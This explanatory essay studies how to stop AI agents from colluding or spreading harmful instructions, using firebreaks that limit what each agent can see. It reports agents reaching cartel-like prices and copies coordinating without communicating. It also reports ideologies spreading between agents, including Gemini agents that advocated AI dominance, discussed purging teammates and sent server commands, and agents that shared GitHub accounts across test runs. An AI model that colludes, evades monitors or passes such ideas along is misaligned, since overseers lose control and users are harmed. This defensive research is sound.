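In the DeepSeek pairs, hiding one agent's view removed about two thirds of the increase. In an example run, the agent that couldn't see its rival chose $1.60 and stayed there despite the other's attempts to raise the price. The other agent eventually gave up and undercut it at $1.55. In the GPT-5-mini pairs, the same change removed only about a quarter of the increase. Those agents charged $2.31 on average when both could see, well above the most profitable joint price, so they may not have been colluding very effectively.

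For GPT-5-mini, an instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Prices set by patient agents with full information fell from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. When one agent's view was also restricted, prices were only 2% below the competitive price, so the firebreak was associated with higher prices among agents told not to collude. Each GPT-5-mini result comes from only five runs. A company that wants its agents to collude could also leave out the instruction.

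Some evidence suggests that agents use what they see to police one another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents raised and lowered prices after their rivals did, and charged more when researchers inserted concerns about price wars into their reasoning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in which four language models compete, gives an example prompt with a plan to hold the price at 2.10 and, if a rival drops below 2.00, match it within one round. An agent has to see its rivals' prices to carry out that plan.

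In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied more of the set-up. In their main market, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices well above cost. Agents that read only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, moved close to the competitive price.

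These arrangements differ in several ways, so the researchers also changed one feature at a time, in a market where the two products were not identical. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most. Changing how agents stated their prices made little difference. The researchers ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. When agents had full histories and could see their rival's prices, 96–99% of their written notes discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and could not see their rival.

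A firebreak may fail if it blocks only one side's view. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent with full information against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after none. The agent copied the rule's price from the third period, they split the customers, and both reached the maximum price by period 21. The rule got there using only its own sales, without looking at its rival's price. In other runs, a language-model agent that could not see its rival learned from its own profits that it could charge almost as much as a rival that kept its price high.

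Results like these are hard for a firebreak to prevent, because an agent has to learn something about how its own work went. The same problem arises with the two code reviewers. Even if neither can read the other's reports, each can tell from its own marks whether the other has started reporting mistakes.

### High prices among agents that see nothing

Seeing rivals doesn't always encourage collusion. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven older learning algorithms, which are not language models. Pairs that used each other's prices reached the competitive region within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000. Seeing prices helped these algorithms learn sooner that undercutting was profitable.

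When an algorithm called UCB, which uses only its own profits, played against a copy of itself, its price was still 93% of the way from cost to the maximum after ten million periods. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) offers an explanation. Two identical algorithms that follow a fixed rule try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found UCB learners synchronize in this way when the noise in their results is low enough.

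*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies simple learners that ignore their competitors' choices. Two such learners always end up with high prices if they use the same deterministic algorithm, but never do in the long run if both use algorithms from a broad class that includes some randomness. Randomness doesn't prevent high prices for every algorithm, however. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that another kind of trial-and-error learner can settle permanently on high prices with no communication or shared data, and warns that tests which look for punishment can miss this.

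Cases like these are closer to correlated failure than to collusion, because the algorithms reach the same result without any agreement to enforce. Buyers pay too much either way, and hiding the algorithms from each other doesn't help.

### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Pricing agents are fairly weak, but much of the worry about AI collusion concerns systems far more capable than people. In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler challenged the view that such systems would inevitably collude. He proposed having several untrusted systems answer questions and check one another's answers, which would be pointless if they all took part in the same deception.

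Drexler argued that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, see one another's actions, and make repeated decisions. It is also easier when they all know that these conditions hold, and when it can succeed without all of them taking part. A designer can reverse each condition. They can assign many different systems to a problem, including critics that look for faults in the others' answers. They can give each system only the information its task requires, through a few chosen channels, and have it answer each question without memory of earlier ones. Drexler pointed out that designers already have reasons to do most of this, since varied critics catch more errors and simple connections between components are easier to manage.

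Removing shared history has the same effect as giving the future no value in the lag calculation, because an agent that meets each partner once and remembers nothing cannot punish anyone later. The myopic DeepSeek agents, which had no reason to weigh later rounds, charged the competitive price. Drexler also proposed denying the systems a shared clock, so that they could not act at the same moment or in a planned order.

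Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, objected that this underestimates the systems. He thought it hubris to expect that people could make twenty much smarter entities betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that nobody had considered. He suggested one in which each system simulates a range of others it might be facing and cooperates if it expects enough of them to do the same.

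Drexler replied that this was not an argument against his proposal. He had claimed that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so an opponent would have to show that collusion defeats all or nearly all of them, which general remarks about smart entities couldn't do. He also objected to treating every highly capable system as a mind with its own goals, since a system can be very good at prediction or design without having any.

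Yudkowsky accepted that some possible group of superintelligences would fail to cooperate, and that fairly weak systems might too. But he asked what people could do with weak systems that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weak systems for engineering and planning, and building strong defences before the dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky still preferred a single AI that thinks only about one engineering task. He feared that AIs whose job is to catch one another lying would have to become good at thinking about minds and deception.

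Drexler seems right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But a company choosing a safeguard needs to know how likely its own arrangement is to fail, so his burden of proof is less useful there. One commenter made this point and added that much of the value of AI models comes from using them on the internet, where limits on communication are hard to enforce.

### Copies that don't need to see each other

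Companies often run many copies of the same model, and the strongest objection to firebreaks is that these copies may act together without seeing any of one another's activity. This could happen in three ways.

Correlated failure is the simplest way for agents to go wrong together without seeing one another. If a model has a blind spot, every copy has it, including the copy that checks the others' work. Random variation in the model's answers won't necessarily help. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, every GPT-5.6 Sol agent cheated without opening the team chat.

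Copies could also coordinate through a focal point, an option that stands out to each of them separately. Two suspects who know each other well might give the same false alibi without having discussed it. Suppose two copies of a model want to exchange a secret signal and must each pick the same code word from a list of ten. If all ten are equally likely, the copies match 10% of the time. If the model picks one word 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, they match about 64% of the time. A firebreak between the copies doesn't change these rates, since the preference comes from their shared training.

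The third way is for an agent to reason that its copy will choose as it does. With the profits from before, and nothing for an agent that colludes while its partner deviates, deviating in a single round earns more whatever the partner does. But if the agent believes its partner will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects to earn 10*q* from colluding and 5*q* + 15(1 − *q*) from deviating, so it expects to earn more by colluding when *q* is above 75%. This reasoning doesn't require later rounds, a threat of punishment, or that the agents see each other.

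Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, but for a firebreak it matters only whether agents reason this way. Keppo and colleagues' myopic pairs offer weak evidence that the DeepSeek model did not reason this way. Both sellers ran on the same model and charged $1.47, but if each had expected the other to match its price, $1.92 would have been better for both. This is far from a direct test, because nothing in the prompt, as the researchers describe it, told the agents that their rival was a copy.

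Some writers on AI risk expect the risk of collusion to grow as systems become more capable. They argue that there are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly, so very capable systems would think alike and could predict one another even if they had different origins. On this view, people could not take part in any resulting bargain because they could not make the same predictions. This is a conjecture about systems that do not exist yet. Similar reasoning would also not be enough, since systems with different goals would still have to choose the same one of many possible bargains.

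Drexler proposed treating copies of a model as a single source of information whenever their agreement matters, so three approvals from the same model count as one. He also argued that limits on communication still restrict copies whenever a plan depends on something only one of them has learned, such as a password.

Plans that require different roles are harder too. If one copy has to distract the monitor while another moves the files, two copies with identical information will choose the same role. They need something that tells them apart and a rule for dividing the work. Green and Porter mention a price-fixing scheme in which makers of electrical switchgear used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to submit the low bid. Agents that can see the date and their own identification numbers could use a similar rule, and copies might all think of the same rule. Drexler's proposal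 to remove shared clocks is therefore more useful than it may first appear.

### What different models add

Using different models should help most against correlated failure. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If two monitors fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second is a copy that fails whenever the first does, 10% still get past both. Most pairs of different models probably fall in between, because companies train them on much of the same text. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, 5.5% of attacks would get past both.

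Different models are also less likely to share a focal point, or to expect others to choose as they do. But they can still reach an arrangement by responding to what they can see. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size, prices rose to 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two copies of the larger model. The mixed pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the two copies. The larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

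Prices rose less when the agents differed more fundamentally, as when a language model was paired with a Q-learning agent, an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error. They rose by only 2% when the algorithm had finished learning and by 8% when it kept learning, and the pair never settled on a stable price. The language model tried to signal cooperation by holding its price steady, but the algorithm did not respond. Different goals also limited price increases, even when both agents ran on the same model. Pairing a patient DeepSeek agent with a myopic one cut the increase by more than half.

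The number of agents that can see one another also affects how well they collude. With three patient DeepSeek agents, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level for two sellers. With four agents the figure was 11%, and with five it was 3%. So a company that splits a large group into pairs to contain cascades may make it easier for each pair to collude. Giving the two agents in a pair different goals, such as writing code and finding faults in it, could partly offset this.

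## Contagion: instructions and habits passed from agent to agent

Contagion, unlike a cascade, gives an agent an instruction or habit it did not have before. Suppose the mail agent learns that three other agents have cheated on the automatic check, but not how they did it. This news could be enough to set off a cascade if the mail agent already knew the trick. But the news alone could not teach it the trick, because contagion requires the content itself to be passed on.

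### Counting readers

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, it is

*R* = *n* × *p*

where *n* is the number of agents that read what an adopter writes, and *p* is the chance that a reader adopts it. With 20 readers and a 10% chance, *R* is 2. One agent passes the idea to two others, they pass it to four, and after five steps an average of 63 agents have it. Chance alone would still end about 18% of these outbreaks early.

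Now suppose the company divides its agents into cells of six. Each agent has five readers, so *R* falls to 0.5. One seed then reaches, on average, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 agents, including itself. The true average is nearer 1.7, because adopters in a small cell share the same few readers. The cells also limit any outbreak to six agents.

An agent that belongs to two cells removes that ceiling. It has ten readers, so its reproduction number is 1. An agent in four cells would have 20 readers, as many as before the company built the cells. The harm one shared agent does depends on how readily agents adopt what they read. The table assumes that the contagion starts with an ordinary member of the first cell and that each adopter gives each reader one chance to adopt.

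| Chance that a reader adopts | *R* for an ordinary member | Average adopters in one cell of six | Chance that the shared agent adopts | Average adopters in both cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 3.5 | 50% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5.6 | 92% | 9.9 |

At 10%, the contagion usually dies out before it reaches the shared agent. At 50%, it spreads to nearly every agent in the first cell. Only the boundary then protects everyone else, and the shared agent carries the contagion across it. If the company had ten cells in a row, each sharing one agent with the next, the contagion would have about a 49% chance of reaching the tenth.

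A real agent's chance of adopting an idea may vary from one reading to the next. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as in "complex contagion", where several exposures together have much more effect than one. Beliefs also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are in contact with one another. A cell is a tight cluster, so its members could get an idea from several agents, while a single shared agent would be the only one bringing it into the next cell. Cells might therefore protect their own members less than the table suggests, and other cells more. The study also found that removing an established belief is harder than preventing it, which favours having a barrier from the start.

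### Ideas passed on in words

By 2024, researchers had shown that malicious prompts could spread themselves from one AI system to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others. An AI model wrote and repeatedly revised messages carrying these ideas, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore show what someone could engineer, but they don't measure how often such ideas arise on their own.

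In the first experiment, six coding agents worked for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent an ideology to spread and allowed it only to send private messages. The other five shared a workspace, and each kept a memory file. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file at the end clearly advocated the ideology.

Some of the ideologies were harmless. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales, wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email to do so. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often left scripts to keep the ideology alive and discussed "purging" teammates that had not converted.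 In one of 20 trials, they also sent commands to the cloud server's management system.

One variation resembled a firebreak with a single gap. The infected agent could message only one teammate, which could message all the others. Few agents adopted the ideology, because it usually failed to spread past that teammate. But the researchers had refined these messages in teams where the first agent could message everyone directly, so the messages had never needed a teammate to pass them on.

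The second experiment selected for messages that could spread from agent to agent. Each message asked agents to do one of four things: save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly alter how code is saved, delete a user's files, or run a script from an unknown source. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased the conversation but kept their files, including an identity file that it inserts into an agent's instructions whenever the agent starts. Each newly infected agent then met agents that had never seen the message. After a small initial drop, the infection rate stayed mostly constant from one step to the next.

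The rate depended heavily on where an agent had stored the message.

| Where the agent stored the message | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an idea tends to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. That means at least two others when *p* is 55%, and at least six when it is 17%. In a cell of six where every agent met the other five, *R* would be 2.75 for messages in the identity file and 0.85 for messages elsewhere. If the company only shrank the cells, it would need cells of two to bring both values below 1. Preventing agents from editing their own instructions might therefore achieve more, unless someone then refined the messages to spread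 through other files.

The content can also change as it spreads. After several steps, one message about American dominance had become one about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. The ideology had faded, but the message kept spreading just as well. A monitor that searched for the original idea could wrongly indicate that the outbreak was over.

A firebreak reduces *n*, but the most effective defence in the study, a short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas, reduced *p*. Warned agents were almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to refine messages to overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the message from its instructions, which a firebreak between them would have prevented.

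Resistance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own instructions and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the first experiment, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with other work often forgot to pass the message on. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, none of the messages that relied on persuasion spread successfully. The researchers found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no sign that any had spread very well, and concluded that the threat is real but currently limited.

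### Associations that messages do not reveal

An overseer who reads a message about AI supremacy can recognise it, but a preference passed on without being mentioned could be harder to spot. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could pass on a preference this way, using subliminal prompting, in which apparently unrelated text changes a model's answers. For example, telling the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They found such links by testing every three-digit number.

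The researchers then arranged six agents in a chain, with each talking to the next, and instructed only the first to love a particular number and share that love. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, and asked each agent 200 times to name its favourite animal.

After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as a model that had no conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. But conversations about random numbers also made agents name lions more often. The first agent named lions 20.2 times as often after discussing linked numbers as after discussing random ones, the second agent 6.3 times and the sixth 2.1 times. The difference at the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

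The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the third answered 74.2% of questions correctly after conversations about numbers linked to correct answers, and 73.8% after conversations about numbers linked to common misconceptions. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the hidden association did.

A message filter would find nothing suspicious here, and Weckbecker and colleagues argue that rewording the messages would not remove the bias either. A firebreak works regardless of the content, so it adds the most to other defences in cases like this. Using different models should also help, because each model has its own links between numbers and concepts. The reproduction number is less useful for this kind of contagion because agents shift towards the preference by different amounts, rather than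 simply adopting or rejecting it, and the shift mostly gets weaker with distance.

### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

Those experiments began with a compromised agent. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead had a malicious user ask a group of honest agents to do something harmful. They varied what agents could see, which a firebreak also changes, but did not measure spread between agents. They compared 13 arrangements in three settings: web browsing, coding and desktop computer use. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed.

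| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, with shared memory | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists who all talk to one another | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| The same, with shared memory | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

In the browser tests, the coordinator broke the user's request into single steps, such as a click or a form entry, that each looked harmless alone. When specialists talked directly, each saw the whole request, and they refused more often. The company can hide agents' work from one another, but it should therefore be careful about hiding the purpose of that work.

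Shared memory had no consistent effect. Its worst result in the desktop tests, an increase from 13.6% to 18.2%, was a difference of only two tasks out of 44. The choice of model often mattered more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any role arrangement and no harmful coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues found no arrangement that was safest in every setting.

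### Routes that outlast the agents

The number of readers includes agents that start after a note is written. Suppose a cell keeps a shared notes file, and the company starts five new agents each day that read it. A harmful note with a 10% chance of adoption has an *R* of 0.5 on the first day. If nobody removes it, 20 agents will have read it after four days, and *R* will be 2. A firebreak between agents that run at the same time does not prevent this.

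Shared memory is the best-documented of these slower routes. In the second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infections could persist only in files, because the software erased the conversation. The researchers warn that once a large share of agents is infected, an overseer may have to reset most of them at once to stop the idea from spreading back to agents already cleaned.

Code repositories can connect agents that never interact directly. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Anderson adds that something in a shared repository could lead many agents astray (a correlated failure) even if none of them wrote it for the others.

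Training data is the slowest route. If a company trains a new model on old transcripts, the model may learn from agents that stopped running months earlier. Removing suspicious text may not be enough. Weckbecker and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model picked up another model's bias by training on that model's apparently meaningless output. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that such a failure may be impossible to trace to a single model. Anderson expects accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to enter future training data, and notes that some OpenAI models interacted with the group of agents during training. But he does not expect this one incident to have a large effect.

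### Whether ambitious goals spread best

Anderson makes an argument that, in his words, "loosely follows" Hu and Mallen's writing on how swarms of agents could indirectly raise the risk of an AI takeover. He argues that ambitious goals take more resources, so an agent that has one is more likely to get stuck alone and recruit others. If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious goals spread most because they give agents more reason to seek influence. When overseers or chance events break up some swarms, the more persistent and better hidden ones survive. If the surviving swarms' transcripts reach training data, each generation of models could be more inclined to form swarms.

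An earlier post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Mallen, 2025), applied similar reasoning to memory. An AI might occasionally object to how its developer treats AI systems and write a note encouraging future copies to care about this too. Values that motivate an AI to influence its successors are especially likely to survive this way. Tests before release could miss the problem because it might appear only after a long series of notes.

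Very little of this rests on evidence. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example. The July attack fits parts of Anderson's argument, since agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared it. But the swarm showed no sign of growing ambition, because it kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its test.

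In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, however, harmful ideologies had a lower *p* than harmless ones. An ambitious goal might still increase *n* by making agents contact more of their peers, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily once an agent tries to spread them.

A commenter on Mallen's post expected memories that help with short-term goals, such as cheating on a task, to outcompete patient plans for power. The commenter also doubted that even a deliberate search could find text that would turn the models of the time into schemers. Mallen replied that AI systems have more reason to think long-term after release, because their work lasts and future copies can continue it. Later experiments don't settle whether a search could find such text. One search found text that spread the idea of AI supremacy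 among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but it failed with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Gemini agents advocated AI supremacy openly, which is different from secretly planning for it.

Mallen's countermeasures include having a copy of the AI without long-term memory check the others, and resetting the AI to its original state. A reset clears an agent's own memory but does not clean a repository that other agents still use, or a model already trained on the transcripts.

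## How the barriers are built and where they leak

Contagion travels through shared files, code repositories and old transcripts, which all exist to support everyday work. A company that builds an observation firebreak has to find and close these routes without stopping that work. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in ordinary programs since the 1970s.

### Lampson's confinement problem

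Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong answers and complain about them, but a leak will usually leave no sign.

He described three kinds of leak. In a storage channel, the program writes something that another program can read, immediately or later. A legitimate channel is an output the program has to send, such as the bill for its services, whose exact amount can encode a few bits of private data. The third is the covert channel, such as the slow server described in the first section.

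Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory between one call and the next. In the second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, messages outlived a conversation only in the agents' files, so this rule would have ended each infection when the conversation ended. His second rule was that any program a confined program calls must be either confined too or trusted by the customer. An agent that can start a helper outside its firebreak and read what the helper reports can get around the firebreak.

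Lampson proposed that the customer should decide what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill, and the owner could accept or reject it. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible effects match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down. Lampson warned that this could require a lot of resources. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information could get through.

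Building these barriers depends on knowing where the channels are. Lampson doubted that anyone could list them rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity, and said his own list was only what he had been able to think of.

### Noninterference and the shared package cache

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave an exact test of whether one user's activity affects what another user sees. They modelled a system as a machine with a state. Users' commands change the state, and what each user sees depends on it.

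Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let out<sub>B</sub>(*w*) be what user B sees after it. Let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) be the same sequence with A's commands deleted. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every possible sequence *w*,

out<sub>B</sub>(*w*) = out<sub>B</sub>(*P*<sub>A</sub>(*w*))

In other words, B sees exactly what it would have seen if A had done nothing. One of their examples is a file that did not exist at the start. For A not to interfere with B, the system must keep reporting to B that the file doesn't exist, even after A has created it.

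Now take two coding agents, A and B, that share a package cache. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from the internet, and a cache keeps a copy of each one so that the next request is faster. The agents cannot message each other or open each other's files. With invented but plausible timings, B's experience might look like this:

| Sequence of requests | What B receives | How long B waits |
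|---|---|---|
| A requests a package, then B requests it | The package | 1 second |
| B requests it, and A does nothing | The package | 20 seconds |

B receives the same code whether or not someone else has already asked for the package, but the wait reveals whether they have. The cache therefore fails the test if waiting time counts as part of what B sees, and otherwise passes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function includes everything the system shows a user, so a proof of noninterference covers only the outputs that people remembered to include in that function.

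The cache can also affect which version of the code B gets. Suppose it keeps its copy of the latest version for a week. If A requested the package on Monday and the developers released an update on Tuesday, B would get the old version on Wednesday. Without A's request, B would have got the new one.

The company could give each agent its own cache, which would mean downloading everything twice. Or it could fill one shared cache before either agent starts and keep their requests from changing it. Even then, heavy use by A could slow the server for B. To pass the strict test, the company would also have to reserve a fixed share of the server for each agent and leave that share idle when the agent isn't using it. A shared package service was a weak point in OpenAI's isolation in 2026, as the next section describes.

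The test suits firebreaks for two reasons. First, it covers every sequence of commands, so it holds regardless of the agents' goals or abilities. Second, A can affect what the overseer sees, and the overseer can affect what B sees, without A interfering with B, because the definition deletes only A's commands and leaves the overseer's in place. One-way visibility can therefore meet the definition, although an overseer who warns B because of something A did still passes some information between them.

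### The Chinese wall

Noninterference in its simplest form fixes in advance who may affect whom. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule from finance in which the barrier instead depends on what a person has already seen. The rule applies to analysts at a firm that advises competing companies, and the UK Stock Exchange's version had the force of law at the time.

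The firm keeps a set of files for each client and groups competing clients into conflict classes. An analyst may open a client's files if they have opened them before, or if they have opened no files from any client in the same class. A new analyst can therefore start with any client. After opening Oil Company A's files, they can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's.

The same rule would prevent the problem in the previous section, where an agent belonged to two cells and carried ideas between them. If the company puts all its cells in one conflict class, a new agent can join any cell, but once it has read that cell's files it cannot read another's. A checking agent would face the same limit. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are clients in its largest conflict class, so a company with ten cells would need at least ten checkers.

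Controlling what people read isn't enough to prevent indirect leaks. One analyst might have access to the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that people may write to a client's files only if they cannot read confidential files from any other client. The rule is strict, because an analyst who has opened two clients' files can no longer write to either.

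"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" (Brewer and Nash, 1989) makes an exception for sanitised information, which hides the client's identity and which everyone may read. Sanitising works only if there is enough data to prevent readers from working out where it came from. For agents, an average over 100 runs might qualify, but an average over two would not, since each agent could use its own result to calculate the other's.

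Brewer and Nash also insisted that the wall apply to a person across all the programs they use. Otherwise, anyone could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. An agent could do the same by starting a helper for each cell, so the company would have to treat everything the helpers read as read by the agent that started them. A fresh run with no memory has seen nothing and can start with no restrictions, but a run that starts from an earlier run's notes should inherit that run's restrictions.

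### Labels that travel with data

Sandhu notes in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the rule needs labels that change over time. Information-flow control is a general way of handling such labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies it to AI agents. FIDES mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email.

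Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on where the data came from. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. When an agent combines pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece was trusted, and only people who could read every piece may read the result. The system treats everything in the agent's context as a possible influence on what the agent does next, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used.

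Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and only Alex and Priya may read it. In another, Marco asks about those sales. After the agent has read both, its reply has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

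Before every action, a separate program called a policy engine checks the labels, without relying on the language model's judgement. FIDES uses two basic rules. An action with serious consequences, such as a bank payment, must not have been influenced by untrusted data. An action that sends data must send it only to recipients who are allowed to read it. If an action breaks either rule, the engine blocks it or asks a person.

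A firebreak could label each piece of data with the agents allowed to read it. Suppose the mail agent is allowed to read the code agent's notes but the invoice agent is not. Anything the mail agent writes after reading the notes carries a label that excludes the invoice agent, so the invoice agent can't get the information indirectly through the mail agent.

The drawback is that an agent's context becomes more restricted with everything it reads, until there is almost nobody it may write to. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding restricted data from the main model. Say a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The process goes like this:

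1. The system stores the emails under a name, and the main model sees only the name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers one question: is there a meeting request?
3. The main model sees the answer, which can only be yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model copies out the date, time and guests under another name.
5. The main model tells the calendar to create an event from whatever is stored under that name.

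An attacker who wrote one of the emails can influence a yes-or-no answer, but can pass only one bit to the main model. A choice among eight options would pass three bits, and free text has no fixed limit. The labels record this capacity, so a rule can accept a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would reject. The second model can still make mistakes, and an email could cause it to write an empty summary, for example.

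FIDES's guarantee covers data that an agent copies into an action, but not what an observer can infer from timing or from which actions the agent takes. If an agent books a meeting only when a secret report contains bad news, anyone who sees the calendar learns something about the report. Costa and colleagues considered the stronger guarantee of noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

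These gaps matter more for a firebreak than for Microsoft's purpose. FIDES assumes that the agent's model is on the user's side and that attacks come from outside. Behind a firebreak, the agent itself may be the problem, and it could choose its actions to send a signal. A company should also be careful with an exception in some of Microsoft's rules, which lets an agent share restricted data if nothing untrusted has influenced it. That makes sense when a trustworthy agent is doing what its user wants, but it would let a misbehaving agent share whatever it liked.

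### Practical measures

Most companies that isolate agents will probably rely on simpler measures.

| Measure | What it hides from other agents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A separate environment and credentials for each run | Files, running programs and account histories | Load on shared hardware and services |
| No shared writable storage | Notes, finished work and messages for later agents | Anything a shared service remembers about past requests |
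| Read-only mirrors of packages and documents | Other agents' changes and uploads | The mirror's speed, and any harmful material already in it |
| Summaries instead of raw reasoning | Methods, excuses and abandoned attempts | Whatever the summary includes |
| Delayed release | What others are doing now | Everything in the end |

If two runs use the same credentials (passwords or access keys) to log in to an account, each may be able to see what the other did there, even from a separate computer. The overseer also can't tell which run took a given action. Giving each run its own account helps only if the agents can't exchange credentials. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, agents used one another's GitHub accounts.

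A mirror is a copy of an outside source, such as a package library, that the company keeps for its agents. Agents can download from it but cannot leave anything in it. Lampson suggested a similar use of copies for files. If one program is reading a file and another wants to change it, the system gives the first program its own copy, so the second cannot tell that anyone was reading. The company has to update mirrors as they go out of date, without letting the agents' requests decide what goes in. Otherwise one agent could signal to another by asking for an unusual package.

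The best figures on summaries come from a related problem, in which an AI assistant plans a trip with an outside AI travel agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes three filters for this setting. One converted the travel agent's free text into a fixed format for the task. Another replaced the user's records with only the details the task needed. A third compared the assistant's choices with rules that GPT-4 had drawn up from earlier simulations. The share of private data that leaked fell from 70% to less than 2%, and the success rate of an attack that persuaded the assistant to delete calendar entries fell from 45% to zero. The rules might miss an attack unlike any in the simulations. A firebreak that uses an AI model to write its summaries has a similar weakness, since the model could fail to recognise an attack and pass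 it on.

If a delay makes agents learn of deviations late enough, collusion stops being worth sustaining, as the earlier calculation showed. A delay could also give the overseer time to remove a harmful note before anyone reads it. But delaying every item by the same amount doesn't hide patterns in the timing. If A finishes pieces of work at 1:00, 1:05 and 1:20, and B receives each exactly a day later, B still sees gaps of 5 and 15 minutes. Releasing everything together at midnight hides those gaps.

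### Covert channels

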